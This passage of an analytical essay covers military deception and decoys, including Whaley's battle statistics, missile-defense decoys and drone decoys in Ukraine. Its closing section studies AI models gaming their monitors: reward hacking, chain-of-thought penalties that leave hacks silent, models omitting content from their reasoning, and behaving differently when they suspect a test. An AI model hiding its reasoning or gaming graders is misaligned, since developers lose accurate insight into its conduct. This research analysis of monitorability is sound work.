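The attacker succeeds half the time with two plausible sites, 67 percent of the time with three, and 75 percent with four. He doesn't have to intend to attack the extra sites, as long as the defender takes them seriously. A defender who guards two real sites at random, like Moriarty choosing between stations, cannot be misled about which one the attacker will choose next, but an imaginary third site still hurts her if she guards it a third of the time.

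Each additional site that the attacker threatens helps less. Going from two sites to three adds 17 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, but going from nine to ten adds only about one. Whaley's data show a similar pattern. Attackers outnumbered the enemy by at least three to one at the point of attack in 7 of 43 operations without feints or diversionary attacks, and in 14 of 31 with two or more. Using more than two brought only a slight further advantage. Stronger armies can mount more feints, so the feints may not explain the whole difference. Threatening too many places can also reveal the real target. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, British planners dropped several imaginary attacks from their deception plan, partly because Sicily was becoming almost the only place in the region that they weren't threatening.

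A successful lie about a single site does better than any number of alternatives, but it is riskier. Suppose the defender believes it with probability b and guards the true site otherwise. The attacker then succeeds with probability b, so he needs her to believe him more than 75 percent of the time to do better than he would with four plausible sites. If disbelief merely leaves her guessing between two sites, his chance is

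b + (1 − b)/2

which is 80 percent when b is 0.6. Daniel and colleagues observe that failed attempts to mislead often do turn into ambiguity in this way, because commanders keep some forces ready for other possibilities.

Daniel and colleagues consider Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 an unusually pure case of misleading. The Germans explained their build-up on the border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain, and encouraged Stalin's belief that they would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Stalin waited for the ultimatum, but the Germans attacked without one. Daniel and colleagues place the southern half of Fortitude only about three quarters of the way toward pure misleading. Most German generals were fairly sure the Allies would land at Calais, but they kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

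### Saving a deception for high stakes

Another maxim comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who analyzed when to use a deception that will work only once. Suppose a double agent could win an advantage worth 1 this year. Each year he has a 90 percent chance of remaining undetected, and if he does, there is a 10 percent chance of an opportunity worth 20. Let V be the value of holding him back until such an opportunity comes:

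V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9V)

This gives a V of about 9.5, so his controllers should have him report truthfully and pass up many small chances to deceive. MI5 did much the same with its agents before the invasion.

The longer an agent has been right about minor matters, the more the receiving staff trusts him and the more useful he is to whoever controls him. He is like the attacker in an earlier section who kept up an act until the final round, except that the Germans also had to work out which round was the last.

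### Whaley's count of battles

These stories are memorable partly because the deceptions succeeded. Whaley tried to find out how typical they were. His 1969 study covers 168 military operations in 16 wars from 1914 to 1968. In 1979 he enlarged the collection to 232 battles in 20 wars through 1973. The figures below are from the 1969 study.

He defined deception as an act the attacker meant to mislead, and surprise as the victim's failure to predict the attack, so either could occur without the other. He graded surprise from 0 to 5 by how many aspects of the attack the victim had got wrong: whether it would come at all, its time, its place, its strength, and the style of fighting. Victims were most often wrong about place, in 72 percent of surprises, followed by time, in 66 percent.

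Of 67 large operations that involved surprise or deception, 49 involved both, 11 only surprise, and 7 only deception. On these numbers, deception produced surprise in 49 of the 56 operations that used it, or 88 percent. Whaley himself puts the chance of surprise at 80 percent or more.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they achieved surprise. Without it, they lost 35 of 59 battles and did far better than they had expected in one. In 50 battles where the victim was wrong about at least three aspects of the attack, the attacker lost only one and far exceeded expectations in 17. The next table shows the average number of victim casualties per attacker casualty, after Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases.

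| | Operations | Victim's casualties per attacker's casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

With the extremes included, the average casualty ratio for all surprise attacks was 14.5, largely because of a few mass surrenders. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the advantage of surprise, since ratios of 10 and 1/10 favor opposite sides equally but average about 5. Whaley notes, however, that totaling the casualties would have made the advantage look even larger.

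### What the count leaves out

Whaley warned that his list of cases was close to complete only for large operations that involved surprise or deception. He selected the rest, including 53 chosen because they involved neither. Those 53 make up most of the battles without surprise, so the contrast between battles with and without surprise depends heavily on which ones he picked.

His search method also favored deceptions that worked. In the introduction to a 2007 reprint, he explains that whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. Suppose attackers used deception in half of 60 surprise attacks and half of 60 attacks without surprise, so that it made no difference. If a historian finds 90 percent of the deceptions in the first group but only 30 percent in the second, his list will contain 27 that "succeeded" and 9 that failed, and deception will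 seem to work 75 percent of the time.

Failed deceptions are hard to find, because an enemy who ignores one has little reason to write about it. If 42 failures had left no trace, the true success rate in the large operations would have been 50 percent instead of 88. Whaley also finished his research shortly before the British and American governments began to open their wartime deception files.

Later work has disputed some of the successes Whaley listed. He credited Cockade, a set of pretended invasions in 1943, with tying down 30 German divisions for a year, and the threat to Norway with holding several more there. The CIA-sponsored study lists both as failures. Whaley also thought that Germany's pretended invasion of England kept about 25 British divisions at home for 18 months, although Shark was part of that pretense. In all these cases the troops stayed where the deceiver wanted them,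 but they might have stayed there without the deception.

The casualty figures have a similar weakness. Whaley wrote in 2007 that a large gap between the two sides' losses is a clue that there was surprise or deception. If he used that clue to find cases, they are not independent evidence that surprise causes lopsided losses. Good generals may also be better at both deceiving and winning, a possibility he acknowledged.

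The figures still have some value. Surprise probably helps attackers a great deal, since an unprepared enemy fights at a disadvantage, and many surprises in the collection clearly followed deliberate deception. But a commander cannot conclude from the figures that his next deception has an 80 percent chance of working.

### How analysts can resist

In *On Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) found nothing in the public record confirming that intelligence services could counter deception effectively, though he cautioned that the record was unclear. Heuer thought collecting more information and staying alert to deception were often not enough, because analysts who know about deception still fit new reports to old beliefs. He recommended tools that make analysts' reasoning explicit and, in some circumstances, a separate staff to look for deception.

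Reports are most useful when they come through channels that a deceiver would have to corrupt separately. The same Allied planners directed the agents, radio traffic and visible preparations that German analysts treated as confirming one another. More aerial photographs of southeast England would have been a better check, but Allied fighters made them hard to get.

Analysts can also test each piece of evidence against rival explanations by asking how likely it would be under each one, not just whether it fits the one they favor. Heuer later developed this method into a formal procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

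| Sign | If it is only an exercise | If it is an attack in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and bridging equipment move forward | Likely | Likely |
| Officers get leave for a pilgrimage | Likely | Likely, as part of the disguise |
| Some reservists go home | Likely | Likely, as part of the disguise |
| Soviet families leave suddenly | Unlikely | Likely |

Reassuring signs should count for little if the enemy could easily stage them. Suppose the analyst from the earlier calculation starts with a 1 in 22 chance of attack and thinks the departure of Soviet families is ten times as likely before a war as before an exercise. The chance of attack rises to about 32 percent, well above the 1 in 15 at which mobilization is worthwhile. But the importance of this sign is easier to see in hindsight. Egypt had expelled most of its Soviet military advisers the year before, so another quarrel could plausibly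 have explained the departure.

Whaley noticed that analysts who identified a dummy tank or camp usually just removed it from their maps. He suggests mapping all the dummies instead, because the pattern might show what the enemy wanted the analysts to believe and which of its real options it was drawing attention away from.

An intelligence staff can sometimes provoke a revealing reaction instead of waiting for evidence. In May 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. They had the base report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, the Japanese reported in a message that AF was short of fresh water. The American fleet was waiting when the Japanese attacked the island. The test worked because the Japanese did not recognize it. An opponent who recognizes such a test can respond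 in whatever way supports his deception.

All these precautions can lead a staff to reject true reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false plants, and a screening method catches 80 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the genuine ones. It rejects 40 plants and 95 genuine reports, so about 70 percent of the rejected reports are genuine. Heuer adds that successful deceptions are easy to remember, which may make analysts suspect deception more often than they should. The argument over whether Israel's Egyptian source was genuine lasted decades. Zeira later claimed that the source had been a double agent, while the chief of the Mossad, which ran him, defended him as genuine.

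Whaley's collection includes ten cases in which detailed plans of attack fell into enemy hands. Five were planted, and the victims believed all of them. One of these was a map that the British left for the Germans in an armored car in North Africa in 1942, falsely marked to show difficult ground as easy going. The other five were real plans that the attacker had lost, and the victims dismissed four. In January 1940, for example, a German aircraft came down in Belgium with plans for attacking the Low Countries, and according to the US Army, the Belgian authorities suspected a trick. The ten cases come from operations that involved surprise or deception, so they probably leave out some lost plans that the enemy read correctly and acted on.

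An honest source can also be wrong because the attacker changes his mind. In Whaley's data, about 44 percent of operations started later than planned, so a spy who correctly reports the planned date of an attack will often look like a liar when no attack comes that day. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, repeatedly warned the Dutch of the coming invasion, but Hitler kept postponing it. By the time Oster sent the correct date in May 1940, the Dutch had heard too many wrong dates from him to trust this one.

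## Decoys and the sensors they are built to fool

The dummy landing craft of 1944 had to fool German analysts looking at photographs. Many decoys today must first fool a radar, an infrared camera or a trained classifier. Engineers can measure how often such a detector errs, at least in tests, so they can calculate how much a decoy helps the side that uses it.

### Three ways to defeat a detector

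Suppose 40 armed drones and 60 decoys are flying toward a city. The defender's classifier flags 90 percent of the armed drones and 20 percent of the decoys as dangerous. That is 36 armed drones and 12 decoys, so 75 percent of the flagged objects are armed.

The attacker can build decoys that look more like armed drones, or disguise armed drones as decoys. He can also make the two look alike, for instance by varying every object's appearance until neither kind has a typical look. The last three rows of the table use invented rates to show how the effects differ.

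| | Armed drones flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are armed | Armed drones not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 36 (90%) | 12 (20%) | 75% | 4 |
| Better decoys | 36 (90%) | 42 (70%) | 46% | 4 |
| Disguised armed drones | 12 (30%) | 12 (20%) | 50% | 28 |
| Both kinds look alike | 20 (50%) | 30 (50%) | 40% | 20 |

Let t be the share of armed drones that the classifier flags and f the share of decoys. The odds that a flagged object is armed are

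(40/60) × (t/f)

In the original attack, t/f is 4.5, so the odds that a flagged object is armed are 3 to 1. Better decoys reduce t/f to about 1.3, which lowers the odds to slightly below even. When t and f are equal, a flag carries no information, because 40 percent of flagged objects are armed drones, the same share as in the whole swarm.

Better decoys let more armed drones through only if the defender can't shoot down everything she flags. Suppose she has only 48 interceptors, just enough for the original attack. With 78 flagged objects and no way to tell them apart, she will stop about 22 armed drones, and 18 will get through instead of 4.

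### What each interception costs

Even a defender with plenty of interceptors has to decide which objects are worth shooting at. Suppose an interceptor costs $500,000 and never misses, and an armed drone that gets through does $3 million of damage. Shooting is worthwhile if the chance that the object is armed exceeds one in six.

In the original attack, she should shoot at the 48 flagged objects and ignore the other 52, because only 8 percent of those are armed. With better decoys, only 22 objects go unflagged, but 4 of them are still armed drones. That is 18 percent, so she should now shoot at the unflagged objects too. Her bill rises from $24 million to $50 million, although the attacker has added no weapons.

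The attack itself would be cheap by comparison. The November 2024 Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* gives an estimated price of $50,000 for a Russian armed drone. Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts Russian decoys below $10,000. At those prices, the whole swarm would cost at most $2.6 million.

The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin mentions, costs $2,500. If it worked as reliably as the expensive interceptor, the defender could shoot at all 100 objects for $250,000, about a tenth of what the attacker spent, and would hardly need a classifier. Western surface-to-air interceptors cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and Maurin attributes Ukraine's development of cheaper ones to this imbalance.

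### Warheads in space

Defenders against nuclear missiles have few interceptors, and a single mistake could lead to the destruction of a city. A warhead traveling from North Korea to the United States would spend 20 to 30 minutes in space. There is no air there to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so light decoys follow the same path as the warhead. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has to pick out the warhead from everything traveling with it and then hit it with an interceptor.

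A panel of eleven physicists and engineers assessed the planned US national missile defense system in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000). They assumed that every component would work perfectly and still concluded that the system would be ineffective against even limited attacks. Among other methods, they studied anti-simulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. In *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, panel member Gronlund (2000) calls this method particularly powerful in space. The attacker can give the warhead an appearance that is easy to copy instead of having to build decoys that look like a real warhead.

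The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes using varied decoys as an alternative to making them look like the warhead. If the decoys all differ from one another and the warhead looks unusual too, looking different no longer identifies the warhead.

The attacker also knows more than the defender. Gronlund points out that the United States is a fairly open society and tests its system for years before deploying it, so an attacker can find out which sensors the system will use, but the United States may learn almost nothing about the attacker's decoys. As in a Stackelberg game, the defender has to commit first, and the attacker chooses a disguise in response.

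Critics of the panel argued that countries new to long-range missiles could not test their decoys enough to trust them. Gronlund replied that these countries don't test their missiles to high standards either, and that the United States had declared one North Korean missile operational after a single test flight. Other critics expected engineers to modify the system to defeat the decoys. Gronlund accepted that this might work in some cases, but new hardware takes years to develop, and the attacker can use that time to prepare another disguise. A quarter-century later, the American Physical Society still considered telling warheads from decoys an unsolved problem.

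The two studies are not fully independent, since one of the physical society's co-chairs also worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Pentagon's testing office is more favorable and has concluded that the complete system can defend against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

Flight tests have done little to settle whether sensors can tell decoys from warheads. Wright (2019) reports in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* that in two early flights, the sensors could not distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead. Later tests left those decoys out. In the first interception test, in 1999, the decoy appeared about six times as bright as the warhead, and the interceptor carried a description of both. During a test in 2000, the decoy failed to deploy properly, and the program's director said on camera that its unexpected appearance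 was a problem for the system. The interceptor failed for another reason, so the test did not show how serious that problem was.

Easy decoys suited the tests' main purpose, which was to show that an interceptor could hit a warhead at all. But the tests could not show how the system would perform against decoys its designers had not described to it in advance.

There have also been few tests. Gronlund wrote that the Pentagon reportedly wanted to be 95 percent confident that the system would be 95 percent effective. Even with no failures, that would take 59 tests, because a system that works exactly 95 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 59 in a row. The American Physical Society counts 20 interception tests since 1999, of which 11 succeeded. Because the enemy chooses the conditions of a real attack, even a perfect record would be evidence only of how the system performs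 under conditions like those tested.

Because interceptors are unreliable, the defense would fire four or five at each object it could not identify, at about $70 million per interceptor. The 44 interceptors in service are enough for 8 to 11 such objects. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, at least one of four will hit 94 percent of the time. But firing four does not stop the warhead if all of them are aimed at a decoy.

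### The disputed tanks of Kosovo

Nobody has tried these missile decoys in a war. Ground decoys have a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, for example, Serbian troops in Kosovo hid their vehicles and set out decoys. Four counts of Serbian losses followed.

| | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
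| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek* based its figures on a draft by investigators who had searched Kosovo after the war. According to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, the magazine wrote that the investigators had found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes.

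Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains much of the difference in the tank counts. The investigators found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. NATO counted all 26, then added 67 vehicles for which it had other evidence. By the time the investigators arrived in July, the Serbs had withdrawn with whatever they could salvage. Grant (2000) writes in *True Blue* that the Serbs had brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks.

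Both articles appeared in the magazine of an association that supports the US Air Force, and Grant had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign. The Serbian count is no more trustworthy, because the general who announced the loss of 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) breaks down NATO's 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO confirmed 93 of them, including 26 wrecks. Another 19 were duplicates, 9 were decoys, and 60 could not be confirmed. Excluding the duplicates leaves 162 claims, of which the known decoys make up 6 percent. If all 60 unconfirmed hits were also on decoys, the share would be 43 percent.

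It could be higher still, because some of the 67 may have been decoys too. NATO accepted a pilot's claim if one other source supported it, and that source could be the video from his own cockpit. A decoy that fools the pilot may also fool an analyst who watches his video. But Grant notes that close to half of all validated strikes had at least three sources.

Phil Haun, who flew an A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, returned in 2010 to six of the places he had bombed. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun 2019) recounts that witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target himself, but not the one in which he had inferred what the target was from other visual signs. The visits provide little evidence about decoys, though, because the Serbs had put many of them in areas that unexploded bombs kept him from reaching.

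Haun saw decoys spread as the war went on. He also doubts that tank counts are a good measure of success. Airstrikes that frighten an army into hiding its tanks will destroy few of them, and Serbian troops went on expelling Kosovo's Albanians without needing their tanks, since they could drive from village to village in stolen civilian cars, which NATO's rules put off limits. Knowing exactly which targets were decoys would settle the argument over numbers, but it would not show how many bombs would have hit real tanks without the decoys.

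### Foam drones and wooden radars in Ukraine

Decoys have become a routine part of the war in Ukraine. According to the Associated Press, Russia planned in late 2022 to mix unarmed drones with armed ones, and began producing the decoys in 2024 at a factory in Tatarstan. By November 2024, the factory was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, and decoys made up more than half of the drones flying toward Ukraine. One anonymous source provided the production figures, and both that source and a Ukrainian electronics expert provided the estimate of the decoys' share. Maurin, writing in October 2026, cites press reports that put the share at 50 percent.

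One Ukrainian soldier described a downed drone that turned out to be stuffed with rags and foam. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said that a drone in flight appears on radar only as a point with a speed, direction and altitude, so defenders have to jam it or shoot it down. Decoys presumably use up ammunition that would otherwise hit armed drones, but the Associated Press doesn't estimate how much. Its finding that less than 6 percent of the drones hit a discernible target covers armed drones and decoys together, so it can't be used to work out the amount.

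Some decoys also collect information. One type carries a camera that shows Russia where the Ukrainian air defenses are when they open fire. Maurin describes a similar trick from January 2025, when he was serving in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians didn't know who held a certain trench, but they knew the Russians listened to their radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to search it.

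Ukraine uses decoys of its own to protect its Patriot batteries, the American-made systems it relies on to stop ballistic missiles. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defense officers writing for the Modern War Institute, write that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. The officers take this as evidence that the decoys work.

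That is plausible, but the Russian numbers could be too high for other reasons. Officials may have lied, counted one target twice, as NATO did in Kosovo, or reported damage to a single launcher as the loss of a whole system. The officers explain more convincingly why crude decoys can be enough. Both sides rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video, and Ukrainian crews stay near the fake equipment and move it as they would real equipment. Even if Russian analysts recognize the decoy when they review the video later, the real battery has already had time to fire or move.

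In January 2026, a Russian drone struck what appeared to be an F-16 at an air base about 200 kilometers behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* notes that the air intake had the wrong shape and the wings drooped, and reports that the Russian unit conceded it had hit a fake, so it is well established that the target was a decoy. Whether the drone would otherwise have destroyed a real aircraft is unknown, because nobody has said whether one was within reach. Ukraine also uses some real F-16s that cannot fly for training. These could serve as decoys too, and no camera could distinguish them from flyable ones by shape.

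Some camouflage is now meant to fool software. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) described Russian trucks painted with bold stripes. Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the laboratory, explained that a model may fail to recognize such a truck because its training data are unlikely to include one. The laboratory gives no evidence that the stripes work. It also notes that people still fly the drones remotely, and a person may well find a striped truck easier to spot than a green one.

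Maurin saw soldiers react to his radio call, but he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result." He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has reason to hope that deception works. He also suggests that a decoy may use up computing capacity or analysts' attention even if a classifier eventually rejects it, but he calls this a hypothesis too.

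### Attackers who know about the decoys

No one could compare the same attack with and without decoys in any of these wars. Researchers have made this comparison on computer networks, where a decoy is a fake machine that wastes an intruder's time and may reveal his presence. In the Tularosa study, more than 130 professional security testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, each tried to penetrate a test network. Only some of the networks contained decoys, and the researchers told only some of the participants that deception might be present, which gave four groups.

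In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the progress of attackers who faced decoys and had been told about them differed most from that of attackers who had neither decoys nor a warning. The warning did not cancel the effect of the decoys.

A warning that some machines might be fake can hinder an attacker, because he then has to doubt the real machines too. If half of the promising machines are decoys, an attacker who doesn't know this wastes half of his attempts, while one who does may also spend time checking genuine machines. In the terms that Daniel and colleagues used for military deception, the warning turns a misleading decoy into an ambiguous one. The testers learned only that some machines might be fake, whereas people in Nairobi learned from the published formula exactly what to change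 to game the app.

The researchers controlled who faced decoys, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the battlefield cases. But it is weaker evidence about determined enemies, because the participants had limited time on an unfamiliar network. A real intruder may have months to learn which machines nobody uses.

### The case for hiders

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that artificial intelligence may favor those who hide, although military planners long expected better sensors and computers to make hiding impossible. A military knows its own forces completely and can use that knowledge to design fakes, whereas its enemy must learn from incomplete and possibly false observations. Geist and Blumenthal point to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response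 to the other. This method had already produced convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and they expect that it could produce false sensor signals too. A program that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can keep those scarce or mix fakes in with them.

Hiders can also try to corrupt the data that the finder's software learns from. *Operations in deception* (Simpson, 2020) discusses systems that combine reports from many sensors and predict what an enemy will do. Designers have no data from future wars, so they must train such systems partly on simulations, which reflect what their intelligence services believe. An enemy can therefore corrupt the training data by misleading those services, or by breaking into the computers and inserting false records.

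Once the system is in use, an adversary might learn which signs trigger a warning and keep each one just below the threshold. If the system keeps learning from new data, he can raise his activity so slowly that it classifies the new level as normal. Egypt used this kind of conditioning on the Suez Canal.

Simpson offers these methods as proposals and describes no military operation that used them, though he cites computer intruders who use the slow method against security software. The opportunities to use such methods have grown since he wrote. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) report that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI to support military decisions, and warn that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy.

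### The case for finders

A finder can retrain the classifier on decoys that analysts have exposed. Maurin accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake. Simpson expects the benefit of corrupted training data to fade once a war begins and the system learns from its mistakes. The disguise on the striped trucks may backfire quickly. If only Russian trucks have stripes, a classifier trained on a few hundred labeled photographs could find them more easily because of the stripes.

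Finders can also add sensors. In the drone example, suppose the better decoys still fool the first classifier 70 percent of the time, but a second sensor flags 90 percent of the armed drones and only 20 percent of the decoys. If the two make errors independently and the defender shoots only at what both flag, she will fire at about 32 armed drones and 8 decoys. The share of armed drones among her targets rises from 46 to 79 percent, but she misses about 8 armed drones instead of 4.

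The improvement comes from adding a sensor that the decoy's designer did not plan for. If the same decoys fool both sensors, the second one adds nothing. But a decoy that has to match a real drone on radar, in infrared and in sound is harder to build than one that has to match it only on radar, which makes the defender harder to fool. The American Physical Society cites a similar 2012 proposal by the US National Academies to combine long observations by radar, infrared and visible-light sensors for missile defense. The current missile defense system has only a limited ability to do this.

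Geist and Blumenthal are skeptical about combining sensors. They argue that the algorithms for merging many observations of many targets work fairly well in quiet conditions but deteriorate quickly amid noise and clutter, which a hider can create. Sensors and software have both improved a great deal since their 2019 article, but software cannot recover a difference that no sensor has recorded. If a decoy and an armed drone produce the same point on a radar screen, training the software on more labeled radar data will not help distinguish them.

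### Who can inspect the wreckage

The argument for retraining also assumes that the finder learns which of its targets were decoys. Suppose an air force strikes 40 real launchers and 60 decoys, and its analysts later recognize the 20 crudest decoys from the video. They record the other 80 targets as real launchers, although 40 of them were decoys. A classifier retrained on these records will get better at rejecting crude decoys, but because the hider's convincing decoys have corrupted the training data, it will also learn to classify convincing ones as launchers.

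Gmail users can open a message and see that it is spam, but in war, checking whether a target was a decoy often requires going to the site and examining what is left. Most Russian drones that Ukraine shoots down fall on Ukrainian territory, where technicians can see which ones carried explosives and match them with the radar and camera recordings. Ukraine can therefore collect reliable labels every night, provided that some sensor records a difference between armed drones and decoys.

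Russia has a harder time checking whether the Patriots and F-16s it hits are real, because it cannot send anyone to examine a target 200 kilometers behind the front. It has to judge from video, intercepted messages and later activity at the site, and Ukrainian crews tend the decoys after a strike to mislead it. The fake F-16 was recognizable by its air intake and drooping wings, but Russia might have recorded a better copy as a destroyed fighter.

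## Monitors of AI systems that can learn to game them

A company that trains an AI model has access to everything the model writes, can measure the activity inside it, and can run it on the same task as often as it likes. But models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they produce more text than people can read. Companies therefore use monitors, which are predictors that judge from an AI system's outputs, reasoning or internal states whether it is misbehaving.

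*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically use one advanced model to watch another by reviewing the second model's actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well an overseer can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

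A monitor is open to attack at the same three points as any other predictor. The model may act differently when its input looks like a test, which changes the case that the monitor judges. Training may reward whatever the monitor misses, so the model's behavior shifts in response to the monitor's verdicts. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive and has no representation of the monitor. The monitor may also have been trained on data that the model produced.

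### Why written reasoning is a useful feature

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a model instructed to read this reasoning was very effective at spotting reward hacking by coding agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. A monitor with access only to the agents' actions and outputs did much worse.

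Written reasoning is informative because it is hard to fake, like schooling in Spence's job market. A model that needs to write down its steps to solve a hard problem will perform worse if it leaves them out. AISI has found that this loss in performance is shrinking. It tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

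AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test measured their ability to omit content, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

AISI still considers monitors useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Google and OpenAI have each reported that their recent models are less monitorable than earlier ones.

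### Selection without intent

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and admits 50 of them in its written reasoning. The developer adds a penalty for every admission a monitor finds. After more training, the model takes 90 shortcuts and admits 10.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty | Change |
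|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted shortcuts | 50 | 10 | −80% |
| Silent shortcuts | 50 | 80 | +60% |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 90 | −10% |

A developer who relies on the monitor sees shortcuts fall by 80 percent, but they have actually fallen by only 10 percent, because the monitor used to catch one shortcut in two and now catches one in nine.

A simple selection process produces these numbers without the model comparing its options or trying to hide anything. Suppose the 100 shortcuts came from 117 attempts, and the model did the other 17 honestly. Each of three training steps then halves the frequency of admitted shortcuts relative to everything else. This reduces the 50 admitted shortcuts to about 6, while the 50 silent ones and 17 honest attempts remain. Scaled back up to 117 attempts, this gives 10 admitted shortcuts, 80 silent ones and 27 honest attempts.

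The calculation also shows that such a penalty does some good when the model already works honestly much of the time, because the penalty moves the model toward whatever else it already does. If there had been 900 honest attempts instead of 17, the same three steps would have left about 7 admitted and 52 silent shortcuts in 1,000 attempts. Shortcuts would really have fallen by 41 percent, although the monitor would have reported a fall of 87 percent. Penalizing admissions is therefore most misleading on tasks where the model seldom works honestly, which are also the tasks where a developer most needs an accurate count.

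Real training rewards many things at once, so it is harder to say why a trait spreads. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. For example, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise an AI system's score in every task, unlike a trick that exploits a flaw in one programming exercise.

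### A penalty on reasoning at Google

A training run at Google produced a pattern similar to the invented one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

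These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the hacks themselves. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and the reasoning mentioned the other 89. If the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. Silent hacks quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61 percent fall is a fall in words. A monitor that counted those words would have reported a great improvement while the hacking got worse. (The estimate is rough because signs of hacking in a solution are not the same as confirmed hacks.)

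Google also did a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty removed those mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway, since models often find more ways to raise their scores as training continues. One small run also can't establish how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

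The reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, when the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. But the developer could only know this by also examining the solutions. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers test a model before they release it to estimate how it will behave in use. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it would have acted differently otherwise. In other tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

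OpenAI has more direct evidence of a change in behavior. Its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Because OpenAI varied what the agents knew and measured the result, there is little doubt that this knowledge caused the change. Shorter reasoning gives the monitor less to judge, though it is not itself misconduct.

Let s be the share of test runs in which a model decides that it is being tested. Let a be its rate of misbehavior in those runs and b its rate in the others. The test will measure

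sa + (1 − s)b

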